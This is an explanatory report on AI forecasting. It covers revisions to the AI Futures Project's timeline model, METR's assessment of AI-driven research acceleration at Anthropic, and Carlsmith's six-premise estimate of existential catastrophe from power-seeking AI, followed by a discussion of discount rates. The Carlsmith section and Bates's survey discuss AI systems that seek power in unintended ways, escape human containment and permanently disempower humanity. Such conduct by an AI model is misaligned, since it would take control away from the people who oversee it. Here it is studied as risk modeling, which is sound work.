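The two years in the first row have two causes. First, the old model left out diminishing returns, so a lasting doubling of research effort meant a lasting doubling of the growth rate, as in the β = 0 case above. The group had not realised it was assuming this. Second, the old model overestimated how much AIs between the present ones and the superhuman coder would speed up research. About half of that overestimate came from the interpolation bug that titotal found, and the rest came from choosing an interpolation method that gave high estimates.

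New data accounted for much less of the shift. About 0.6 years of the last row, an eighth of the whole shift, came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old parameters had predicted. The group wrote that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had. The changes interact, so their exact shares depend on the order in which one makes them, but new data would not account for most of the roughly five-year shift in any order.

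The old model's parameters for that stage did not include β, so varying them would not have revealed the missing diminishing returns. Adding β was a structural change, and together with the weaker early AIs, it moved the date further than anything else.

### Anchoring on uplift and revenue

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had come to see the time horizon as a weak basis because of disputes over its threshold and curve. They added two other ways to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

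The simplest version of the uplift method is the earlier three-parameter coding example. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of 5 months for the amount by which uplift exceeds 1. These put the milestone 21 months after August 2026, in May 2028. The table replaces his inputs with other figures the group cites.

| Inputs | Wait | Automated Coder |
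|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32 at the milestone, as in the full model | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from Anthropic's staff surveys | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4, from the same surveys | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Both survey figures | 9 months | May 2027 |

The threshold matters little here, which was one reason for the switch, but the surveys matter a great deal. They show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means its excess over 1 doubled every two months. Correcting for one unusually strong model, Mythos Preview, lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Lifland and colleagues point out that exaggeration by employees doesn't affect the doubling time if they always exaggerate by the same proportion. The estimate would be distorted, however, if enthusiasm for the tools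 has grown. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it gave little evidence about risk, citing the small sample, coarse questions, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

The three-parameter model closely resembles Kwa's. In his equations, research labour is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − f), which equals 1 + (C × S ÷ E)^v. The excess over 1 is a power of effective compute, so it grows exponentially whenever effective compute does. Kwa's range for v implies that this excess doubles every 5 to 14 months at the growth rates of early 2026. Kokotajlo's 5 months is at the fast end of that range, though his figure is for coding alone and Kwa's covers all AI research. Kwa also sets a threshold of 99% automation, which is a 100-fold uplift. The doubling time and the threshold account for most of the gap between Kokotajlo's date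 of May 2028 and Kwa's of late 2032.

Kwa expects uplift to give tighter forecasts than time horizons, but the AI Futures Project's members were sceptical, and an exchange between them shows why. Kwa reasoned that if AI could do at most 20% of AI research at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, automation must be rising quickly. He derived the 37.5% from the group's estimate of present uplift, 1.6. Extending that pace to 99% automation gives late 2031. One of the group then told him that the 1.6 on its website was out of date and should have been 1.8, which changes the result to early 2030. A change of 0.2 in present uplift therefore moved the date by 20 months, and the uplift estimates from the METR study and the Anthropic survey differ by nearly 3.

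For the revenue method, the group relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points so far. A forecaster extends the relation and guesses the company's revenue when it first achieves an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on prices and on how much compute a company gives to customers instead of research. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, and the group expected growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

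Kokotajlo got almost the same date from the time horizon, uplift and revenue. He took this as some reason for confidence, although he had guessed the thresholds for all three. His fourth check was the pace of events, which seemed to be about 75% of that in the *AI 2027* scenario. That pace would bring an Automated Coder in mid-2027.

His median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026, as Kokotajlo and colleagues reported. The August forecasts, which include each person's adjustments to the model's output, were:

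| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three used the same equations and had the same evidence. Their medians are about two years apart, and their 90th percentiles are forty years apart.

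### What METR found at Anthropic

Until November 2026, the best public evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research came from staff surveys and small trials. That month METR, an outside group, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which uses the company's internal records to estimate how much faster it is improving its models and how much of the change is due to AI. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

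According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees. METR held about 15 interviews, examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and took no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR worked entirely from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

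The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement was a factor of about 2 on well-specified tasks, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

The interval covers the noise in the data under one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so defensible choices of method could nearly eliminate the estimated acceleration or make it much larger. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

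The estimate also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, Mowshowitz writes, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and that its pace otherwise stayed the same. That is hard to argue once the internal models are included.

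METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This is the most important number for the feedback loop and the hardest to check, because the reasons for it are redacted. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself.

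Other writers had already proposed explanations that don't depend on a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether Anthropic had merely caught up after lagging on the ECI, or had made an unusually large one-off increase in training compute. He doubted at the time that AI was making Anthropic's researchers productive enough to explain the jump. METR's finding on compute counts against the one-off increase but leaves open the catching-up explanation, which fits the lower figure for all developers.

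Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

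### From an acceleration to a date in 2027

Five days after METR published, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast. Their figure of 1.7 for the speed-up due to AI follows from METR's two estimates, a pace 1.9 times normal and four fifths of the increase due to AI. Four fifths of 0.9 is about 0.7, which is added to the normal pace of 1. Even in Kokotajlo's August distribution, a speed-up of 1.7 had less than a 4% chance.

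How surprising this is depends on which of METR's figures one uses. If AI's share is 80% throughout, the estimate of 1.4 for all developers becomes an AI speed-up of 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so this is at the top of his range. The lowest estimate, 1.1, would mean AI had hardly sped up progress.

Lifland and colleagues left their model and its parameter distributions unchanged, but kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for the SAR in these runs is February 2027. In the typical run of this group, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026.

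Filtering is a standard way to update a model on new data, but it works badly when the data are this far from the model's predictions. The few runs that match are those with extreme parameter values, and they may match for the wrong reason. If AI is speeding up research in a way the model leaves out, filtering attributes the speed-up to research taste instead and projects that effect forward. The group's second test points to this kind of problem. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates became later, because many of the fast runs did not match the earlier history.

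The group also made several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for how much research it has automated | late 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

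Most of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which biases their dates late. Staff reports may err towards early dates. All five rows use recent data from or about Anthropic, so an error in those data would move several dates at once.

All the forecasters now think the SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They said METR's assessment contributed most to the change, whereas their December 2025 revision, eleven months earlier, had come more from changes to the model than from new evidence. They wrote the latest update quickly because they considered it urgent, and they reached no firm conclusion about what had been wrong with their model.

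### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling the pace of researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute, but the extra speed has to come from algorithms alone. Suppose algorithms normally contribute growth a and compute contributes c. Doubling total growth while c stays the same requires algorithmic growth of 2a + c, which is 2 + c/a times the normal rate. Cotra estimates this multiple at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

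Second, researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster requires making labour 4 to 9 times faster.

Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour. Cotra estimates that after several months, researchers need to be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. She stresses that this means each person does ten days of work in a day, which is worth much more than having ten times as many staff. Anthropic employees informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

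The second step affects the answer most. If labour counted for two thirds of progress and experiment compute for one third, the required speed-up before the third step would be about 3 to 5. If the shares were reversed, it would be 8 to 27. Neither split is absurd, so the match with employees' reports only weakly supports the equal split, especially given METR's doubts about earlier staff surveys.

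Applied to Kwa's equations, the same argument implies that AI already does far more of the research than he assumed. With compute growing 2.6-fold a year and software fivefold, a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires algorithms to improve about 2.1 times as fast. At the middle of Kwa's range for α, that takes 35 times as much research labour, which in his model means that AI already does 97% of the tasks. Even the largest α in his range implies 88%. Kwa assumed that AI could do only 25 to 50% of the research in January 2026, and his midpoint settings do not reach 97% until 2031. His labour term counts workers instead of their speed, so 35 is closer to Cotra's figure than it looks. In the AI Futures Model, multiplying the workforce by 35 is equivalent to roughly a sixfold gain in speed.

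At least one of these numbers must be wrong. AI may account for less of the acceleration than METR guessed, AECI may overstate the acceleration, or labour may matter more to progress than Kwa assumed. If labour matters more, the feedback loop is stronger than in Kwa's model, and freezing AI's contribution would delay 99% automation by much more than nine months. A forecaster who keeps Kwa's exponents has to believe either that Anthropic has automated nearly all its research or that most of the acceleration came from something other than AI.

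Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A toy model by Tom Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues include in their update, gives about the same time and would put the SAR in 2027. Davidson's result holds only if software improvements can keep accelerating without any growth in compute. The nearest equivalent in the AI Futures Model is the comparison between m and β, where Lifland's median values from December 2025 fell slightly short of break-even. In August he raised his estimates of how fast AI's research taste improves and how much the best researchers' taste is worth, after seeing early results from an unpublished evaluation. Both changes raise m. METR's assessment of bottlenecks might help determine β, but Anthropic redacted it.

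## Why do models of AI catastrophe give such different probabilities?

Models of AI catastrophe usually multiply the probabilities of several steps that must all happen, starting with the arrival of powerful AI. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that AI systems outside human control will cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070.

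### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at skills that bring power, such as science or strategy. He gave each of the argument's six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

Open Philanthropy asked other people to do the same, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their answers. The table shows the answers of four reviewers, including the AI researcher Ben Garfinkel and the philosopher David Thorstad. The last column gives the medians for 21 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, who answered in 2023.

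| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Super-forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 30% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 15% | 75% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
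| 4. Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 30% | 80% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| **Product of the six** | 5% | 0.4% | 30% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| **Stated overall probability** | 5% | 0.4% | 30% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

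Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the highest overall estimate of the risk, above 77%, which is more than three million times Thorstad's.

Small disagreements compound when a model multiplies probabilities. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, six at 80% give 26%, and six at 60% give 5%. Each of Lifland's probabilities is no more than double Carlsmith's, yet his total is six times as high. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the premises. Raising each of the first five by a seventh would have been enough to produce that change.

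The timeline forecasts affect the first premise most directly. If powerful AI arrives in the next few years, that premise becomes nearly certain, but Carlsmith's original total rises only from 5% to 8%. An early date could also raise the later probabilities, for example by leaving less time to make the systems safe, but the model has no equation for that, so the user has to adjust them by hand.

When a model multiplies the probabilities of its premises, a 1% relative rise in any of them raises the total by 1%, so the premises can't be ranked by elasticity. They differ, though, in how far they could move. Raising any one premise to 100% would bring Carlsmith's total to at most 13%, whereas lowering any one far enough would bring it close to zero. Thorstad's result depends mostly on his low values for premises 3 and 5. With Carlsmith's 40% for each, Thorstad's total would be 0.7%.

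Eight reviewers besides Thorstad gave a number for every premise. The total is the product of these numbers, so its logarithm is a sum, and one can divide the reviewers' disagreement among the premises. Premises 3 and 5 each account for about a quarter of the variance in the logarithm of the total, premise 1 for a fifth, and premise 2 for 2%. The sample is small, but no single premise accounts for most of the disagreement within it. The superforecasters' disagreement with Carlsmith is more concentrated. They thought the first three premises together were twice as likely as he did, and the last three about fifty times less likely.

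Carlsmith also tried low-end and high-end values for his premises, which gave overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%. He reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

### Steps and routes

The number of steps in a model is a structural assumption that can change its result. Carlsmith reformulated his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between versions, so the match is weak evidence that the number of steps doesn't matter. Someone who gives every likely-sounding step 80% would get 51% from three steps, 26% from six and 7% from twelve. A commenter on the reviews pointed out that a modeller could also add conditions that almost nobody doubts, such as the universe not being destroyed first by vacuum decay. Ten such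 conditions at 99% each would cut the total by about a tenth.

Counting more routes to catastrophe raises the probability. Carlsmith's figure covers only catastrophes in which AI seeks power and all six premises hold, so he called it a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit one of the premises. It also leaves out people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans into five types, according to whether states, institutions, individuals, AI itself or nobody intended it, and humanity has to avoid all five to survive.

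If five independent routes to catastrophe each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 23%. It would be 25% if no two routes could happen together, and 5% if all five always happened together. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns that a modeller can also inflate the total chance. Adding twenty more independent routes at 1% each, which seems too small to argue about, would raise the 23% to 37%.

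Soares objected that Carlsmith had the structure backwards, because survival requires many things to go right. Suppose six independent events each have an 80% chance of happening. If a catastrophe requires all six, its probability is 26%, but if preventing one requires all six, the probability of catastrophe is 74%. The user of a model therefore needs to ask which outcome depends on many events before looking at the numbers.

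Engineers use fault trees, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes as networks of AND and OR gates. An AND gate requires every event below it to happen, while an OR gate requires only one. The probabilities also depend on whether the events are independent. If four safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is about 6% if they fail independently, but 50% if a single shared weakness causes all the failures.

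*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) criticises such "linear" models of AI risk, arguing that for someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another, the relations between the layers make doom more probable than it first appears. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces several interacting routes but declines to give a probability, on the grounds that multiplying one universal list of factors would hide differences such as those between misuse and a gradual loss of human control.

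### Are long chains biased?

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the misuse of long chains of probabilities the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, and therefore a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which Trump went on to win.

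Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes two of Yudkowsky's complaints. One is that people do not update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. A candidate who has won the first four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the fifth should look easier. The other is that people avoid very high probabilities because they sound overconfident. He warns that anyone who refuses to use them can drive the probability of anything towards zero.

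A made-up example shows the first problem. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 30% chance. The probability of catastrophe is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, which is 27%. Averaging the chance of each step first, which gives 60%, and then multiplying the six steps together gives only 5%.

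Conditional probabilities give the right result. Each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control, so the chances of the six steps should be 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, which multiply to 27%. The standard reply to Yudkowsky is correct that the multiplication rule is exact and the error lies in the numbers people put into it, but those numbers are hard to get right. Someone who raised the last five probabilities above 60% by only half as much would get 12%.

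Some of the reviewers' answers suggest that multiplying the probabilities biases the result downward. Garfinkel was surprised that his numbers multiplied to 0.4%, because he would have guessed a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall, partly because he suspected this bias. The superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1%, five times the product of their medians. However, a product of medians need not equal the median of the products.

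The direct guesses are not necessarily better. Carlsmith notes that guessing the conclusion directly can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. These gaps are fivefold at most, so the bias can explain only a small part of a disagreement that spans a factor of millions.

### When the mean and the median disagree

Suppose a modeller thinks each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 30% or 90%, this time independently. The mean of the product is still 0.6⁶, or about 5%, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. But the median is only about 2%. Each low draw makes the product a third of what a high draw would have given, and no later step can make up for it because probabilities can't exceed 100%. The mean is higher than the median because nearly all the draws are high in a few runs.

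*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 contest entry by Bates (posted under the name Froolow), applied this idea to Carlsmith's model. Bates adapted the premises to estimate the probability that an AI ever gets out of control, given that somebody builds advanced AI, and surveyed 42 readers of websites that often discuss AI risk. In each simulation, he picked a random respondent's answer for each step, drawing again for every step, and multiplied the answers. He borrowed the method from a 2018 paper on why humans have seen no alien civilisations.

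In about half of Bates's 5,000 simulations the risk was below 3%, while in about 5% of them it was 50% or more. He wanted readers to look at the whole distribution, but his essay also gave 1.6% as its headline figure and best estimate. The figure from the survey was 18.7% before he allowed for uncertainty, and the same survey supports several other figures.

| How the answers are combined | Kind of average | Risk |
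|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own six answers | Mean | 17.3% |
| Answers mixed between respondents | Mean | 9.6% |
| Answers mixed between respondents | Median | just under 3% |
| Each respondent's own six answers | Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between respondents | Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

To take a geometric mean of odds, one converts each of n probabilities to odds, multiplies them, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. This average has worked well for combining several people's forecasts of one event. Readers of the essay objected that it is the wrong average to use across possible worlds with different levels of risk.

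If an electric heater is equally likely to come from a batch in which 0.1% of heaters catch fire or one in which 50% do, its chance of catching fire is 25%, the mean of the two rates. The geometric mean of odds gives 3%, and an insurer who set premiums on that basis would charge too little to cover its claims. The mean is the relevant figure for someone who has to act without knowing which scenario is true, and the mean probability of catastrophe in Bates's own simulations is 9.6%.

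The distribution of risk across possible worlds matters to someone who can learn more before acting. Bates recommended research into whether the real world is one of the low-risk ones. He found that the most informative of Carlsmith's steps was the fifth, whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. This step also accounted for almost all of the difference between the 14 respondents who called themselves experts and the rest. The experts gave containment about a 75% chance of failing, and the others gave it about 50%.

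Another objection is that people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others, and mixing different people's answers at random erases that pattern. Suppose one person gives every step 10% and another gives every step 99%. Their totals are 0.0001% and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Mixing their answers lowers the mean to under 3%, because nearly every simulation then contains at least one 10%. In Bates's survey, mixing cut the mean from 17.3% to 9.6%, though missing answers may explain some of the difference. Bates called this the strongest argument against his method, but thought an error of about that size was tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude.

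He also tested how the model's structure affected the results by merging some steps to leave four. Extremely low results became rarer, but the geometric mean barely changed. The survey is another weakness because it measures the opinions of a self-selected group, and the spread of those opinions may not match the real uncertainty.

The mean and the median also differ in a much larger survey of 1,321 AI researchers, which *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares with answers from AI models. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so a journalist could accurately report either as the average. The AI models' mean and median were both about 10%, because their answers varied much less. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk, since they were trained on much of the same text.

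### Sensitivity analyses since 2025

Recent risk models with a published sensitivity analysis mostly cover narrower questions than Carlsmith's. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the frequency of attempted attacks by the probability that an attack succeeds and the harm it does. Experts give a range for each input, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines the ranges. Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in an overall claim normally requires extremely high confidence in every part. To be 95% sure of a claim with six independent parts, for example, one must be over 99% sure of each.

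*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Its sensitivity analysis covers the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack. It uses delta indices, which measure how much learning the value of one input would shift the whole distribution of losses, whereas Sobol indices measure only the effect on the variance.

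*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) estimates the risk that a state secretly develops nuclear weapons under three levels of AI progress. Varying six parameters one at a time changed the estimated risks but not the order of the scenarios, with the most advanced AI always producing the highest risk. The ranking is therefore more robust than the probabilities, although varying one parameter at a time can miss interactions between parameters.

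*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) tests a condition for human survival in a model of cooperation between people and AI. Its parameter ranges are illustrative, and the results depend on both the ranges and how the analysis samples the parameters. The probability of a shock that destroys many AI systems at once is especially uncertain, because there is no record of such events to estimate it from.

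Other models take the probability of catastrophe as an input. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements to restrain AI development, uses 75% for development at full speed and 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and are based on judgement. The study treats 75% as the top of a range and repeats its analysis with 25%.

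## What does the discount rate do to the value of preventing extinction?

To judge whether a precaution against human extinction is worth its cost, a modeller has to put a value on the future that extinction would destroy. That value depends on how heavily the modeller weights later years and on how long humanity would otherwise last.

### The present value of a future that may end

Suppose humanity gains a constant benefit v every year, such as the total welfare of everyone alive. With a discount rate ρ, the benefit t years from now has a weight of e^(−ρt). If humanity also faces a constant yearly hazard h of extinction, people will still be there to enjoy that benefit with probability e^(−ht). Multiplying the two and adding up all the years gives

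present value = ∫ v × e^(−(ρ + h)t) dt = v ÷ (ρ + h)

where the integral runs from now to infinity. A savings account works the same way: to pay out €1 a year forever at 1% interest, it has to hold €100. The table measures value in years of v.

| Combined rate ρ + h | Value of the whole future | Share from after the first century | Value of cutting extinction risk now by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
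| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 10 years |
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 1 year |
| 3% | about 33 years | 5% | 4 months |

The value of the future depends mostly on the larger of the two rates. If ρ is 1%, lowering the hazard from 0.1% to 0.01% raises that value only from 91 years to 99. If ρ is zero, the same change raises it from 1,000 years to 10,000.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone, and thought the second many times worse because of all the later lives that would be lost. Whether the formula gives the same result depends on the rate. Suppose the population stays at 1% of its old level for 200 years after the first war and then recovers. Extinction is then 5.6 times as bad as the first war at a combined rate of 0.1%, 17% worse at 1%, and only about 1% worse at 3%.

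### Money and welfare

Economists discount future benefits because people may care less about later benefits as such (pure time preference), because future people will probably be richer, and because there may be no future people. The Ramsey rule, named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, combines pure time preference with growing wealth:

discount rate for money = ρ + η × g

Here ρ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra euro loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra euro is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. At 2% growth, people are twice as rich after 35 years.

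The ηg term applies only to money, because a richer person gains less from an extra euro. A year of her life contains no less welfare, and extinction would take away the whole year. Pure time preference, if justified at all, applies to both welfare and money, as does the chance that nobody survives.

*Discounting for climate change*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, lists the values that leading climate economists have used. The last column of the table adds what each value of ρ implies about extinction.

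| Economist | ρ | η | g | Rate for money | Value of the future at ρ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1,000 years |
| William Nordhaus | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | 100 years |
| Martin Weitzman | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | 50 years |

Stern's 0.1% rate is his assumed yearly chance that humanity dies out for reasons unrelated to the climate. He set pure time preference to zero.

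Stern's discount rate is 3.6 percentage points lower than Nordhaus's, so Stern gives money a century away about 37 times as much weight. Three quarters of that difference in rates comes from ηg, which doesn't apply to lost welfare. Their values for preventing extinction differ by a factor of 10. Someone who applied Nordhaus's full 5%, which is a rate for money, to welfare would value the future at 20 years instead of 100. Drupp et al. (2015) surveyed 197 discounting experts on each part of the Ramsey rule separately, which is more useful here than a survey of overall rates because an overall rate doesn't show how much of it applies to welfare.

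### Should later welfare count for less?

The main argument for a zero rate is impartiality. Curing a headache does the same good whatever the year, and Ramsey, Stern and many others see no reason why the date should matter. If a rate of 1% a year also applied to the past, a death 500 years ago would count nearly 150 times as much as a death today, which is absurd. If the rate applies only to the future, people will predictably regret earlier choices even when they have learned nothing new.

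Greaves adds an argument from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, and that she would be slightly better off in the next, with no effect on anyone else. The later life seems better, since it is better for Sarah and worse for no one, but it can rank as worse under a positive discount rate.

The economist Kenneth Arrow, however, argued that a zero rate demands too much. He calculated that, under plausible assumptions, it would require people to save over two thirds of their income for later generations. He also thought that people are morally permitted to favour their own generation, much as they favour their own families. Cowen and Parfit respond that such objections concern what people are obliged to do, and that a benefit can be just as valuable later even if nobody has a duty to maximise value.

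Others avoid Arrow's result with a higher η, which lowers the value of saving for people who will be richer anyway. This answer to the worry about excessive sacrifice works less well for extinction, because the benefit of being alive does not shrink as future people get richer.

A more technical argument for discounting is that without it, an endless future can have infinite value, and we can't compare one such future with another. But any positive rate, however small, solves that problem, and so does a small constant extinction hazard.

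Nordhaus instead argued that the discount rate is "observable in the marketplace", and cited returns of around 6%. But market returns reveal at most the discount rate for money. If that rate is 4% and growth is 1.3%, then ρ could be 2.7% with an η of 1, or 0.1% with an η of 3. The first pair makes the future worth 37 years and the second 1,000. Market data can't be used to tell which pair is right, so for extinction ρ remains a free parameter even if one accepts Nordhaus's method.

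Nordhaus and Weitzman also objected that Stern was overriding the preferences people show when they save and invest. Those choices partly reflect how people discount their own later years, which is weak evidence of how much weight they should give to other people's lives. Future people cannot take part in today's markets. The economist Arthur Pigou thought a government should act as a trustee for them, while Stephen Marglin thought a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present citizens. That dispute is about the purpose of government, so better measurements of interest rates would not settle it.

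### When the rate itself is uncertain

*Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) shows that someone who is unsure of the discount rate should average the discount factors, not the plausible rates themselves. A discount factor is the weight a benefit at a particular date receives under a given rate. Under high rates, this weight shrinks to almost nothing within a few centuries, so the average eventually depends almost entirely on the lowest rate.

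Suppose combined rates of 0.1%, 1% and 3% are equally likely. The effective rate from one year to the next then falls with distance:

| Years from now | Effective yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37% |
| 100 | 0.46% |
| 300 | 0.16% |
| 500 | 0.11% |

Discounting at the average of the three rates, 1.37%, would make the future worth 73 years. Averaging the three values instead (1,000, 100 and 33 years) gives 378 years, 88% of which comes from the case with the lowest rate.

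The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that the same reasoning makes the effective rate rise if one converts everything to its value at a future date instead of its present value. According to Greaves, most economists who have worked on this puzzle accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, though they disagree about why it holds. Some governments use declining rates. The British government's 2003 guidance recommended 2% for effects 126 to 200 years away and 1% for later effects.

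The method is harder to justify when the uncertainty is moral. In 2001 Weitzman applied it to the opinions of 2,160 economists, which mixed forecasts of growth with views about fairness. Averaging over future growth makes sense because it is an unknown fact. It is much less clear that someone convinced that ρ is 1% should let a small chance of being wrong about ethics determine nearly the whole answer.

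### Why higher risk need not make prevention more valuable

David Thorstad, the reviewer with the lowest estimate in Carlsmith's table, argues in *High risk, low reward* that a higher probability of extinction often does not make preventing it more valuable. He does not rely on pure time preference, and he accepts, for the sake of argument, the high risk estimates that he doubts.

Let c be the value of one century of human life and r the risk of extinction in each century, which stays the same forever. If humanity survives this century, it gains c and then faces the same prospects again. Call the value of surviving S. Then

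S = c + (1 − r) × S, so S = c ÷ r

An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r. Its value is therefore

f × r × (c ÷ r) = f × c

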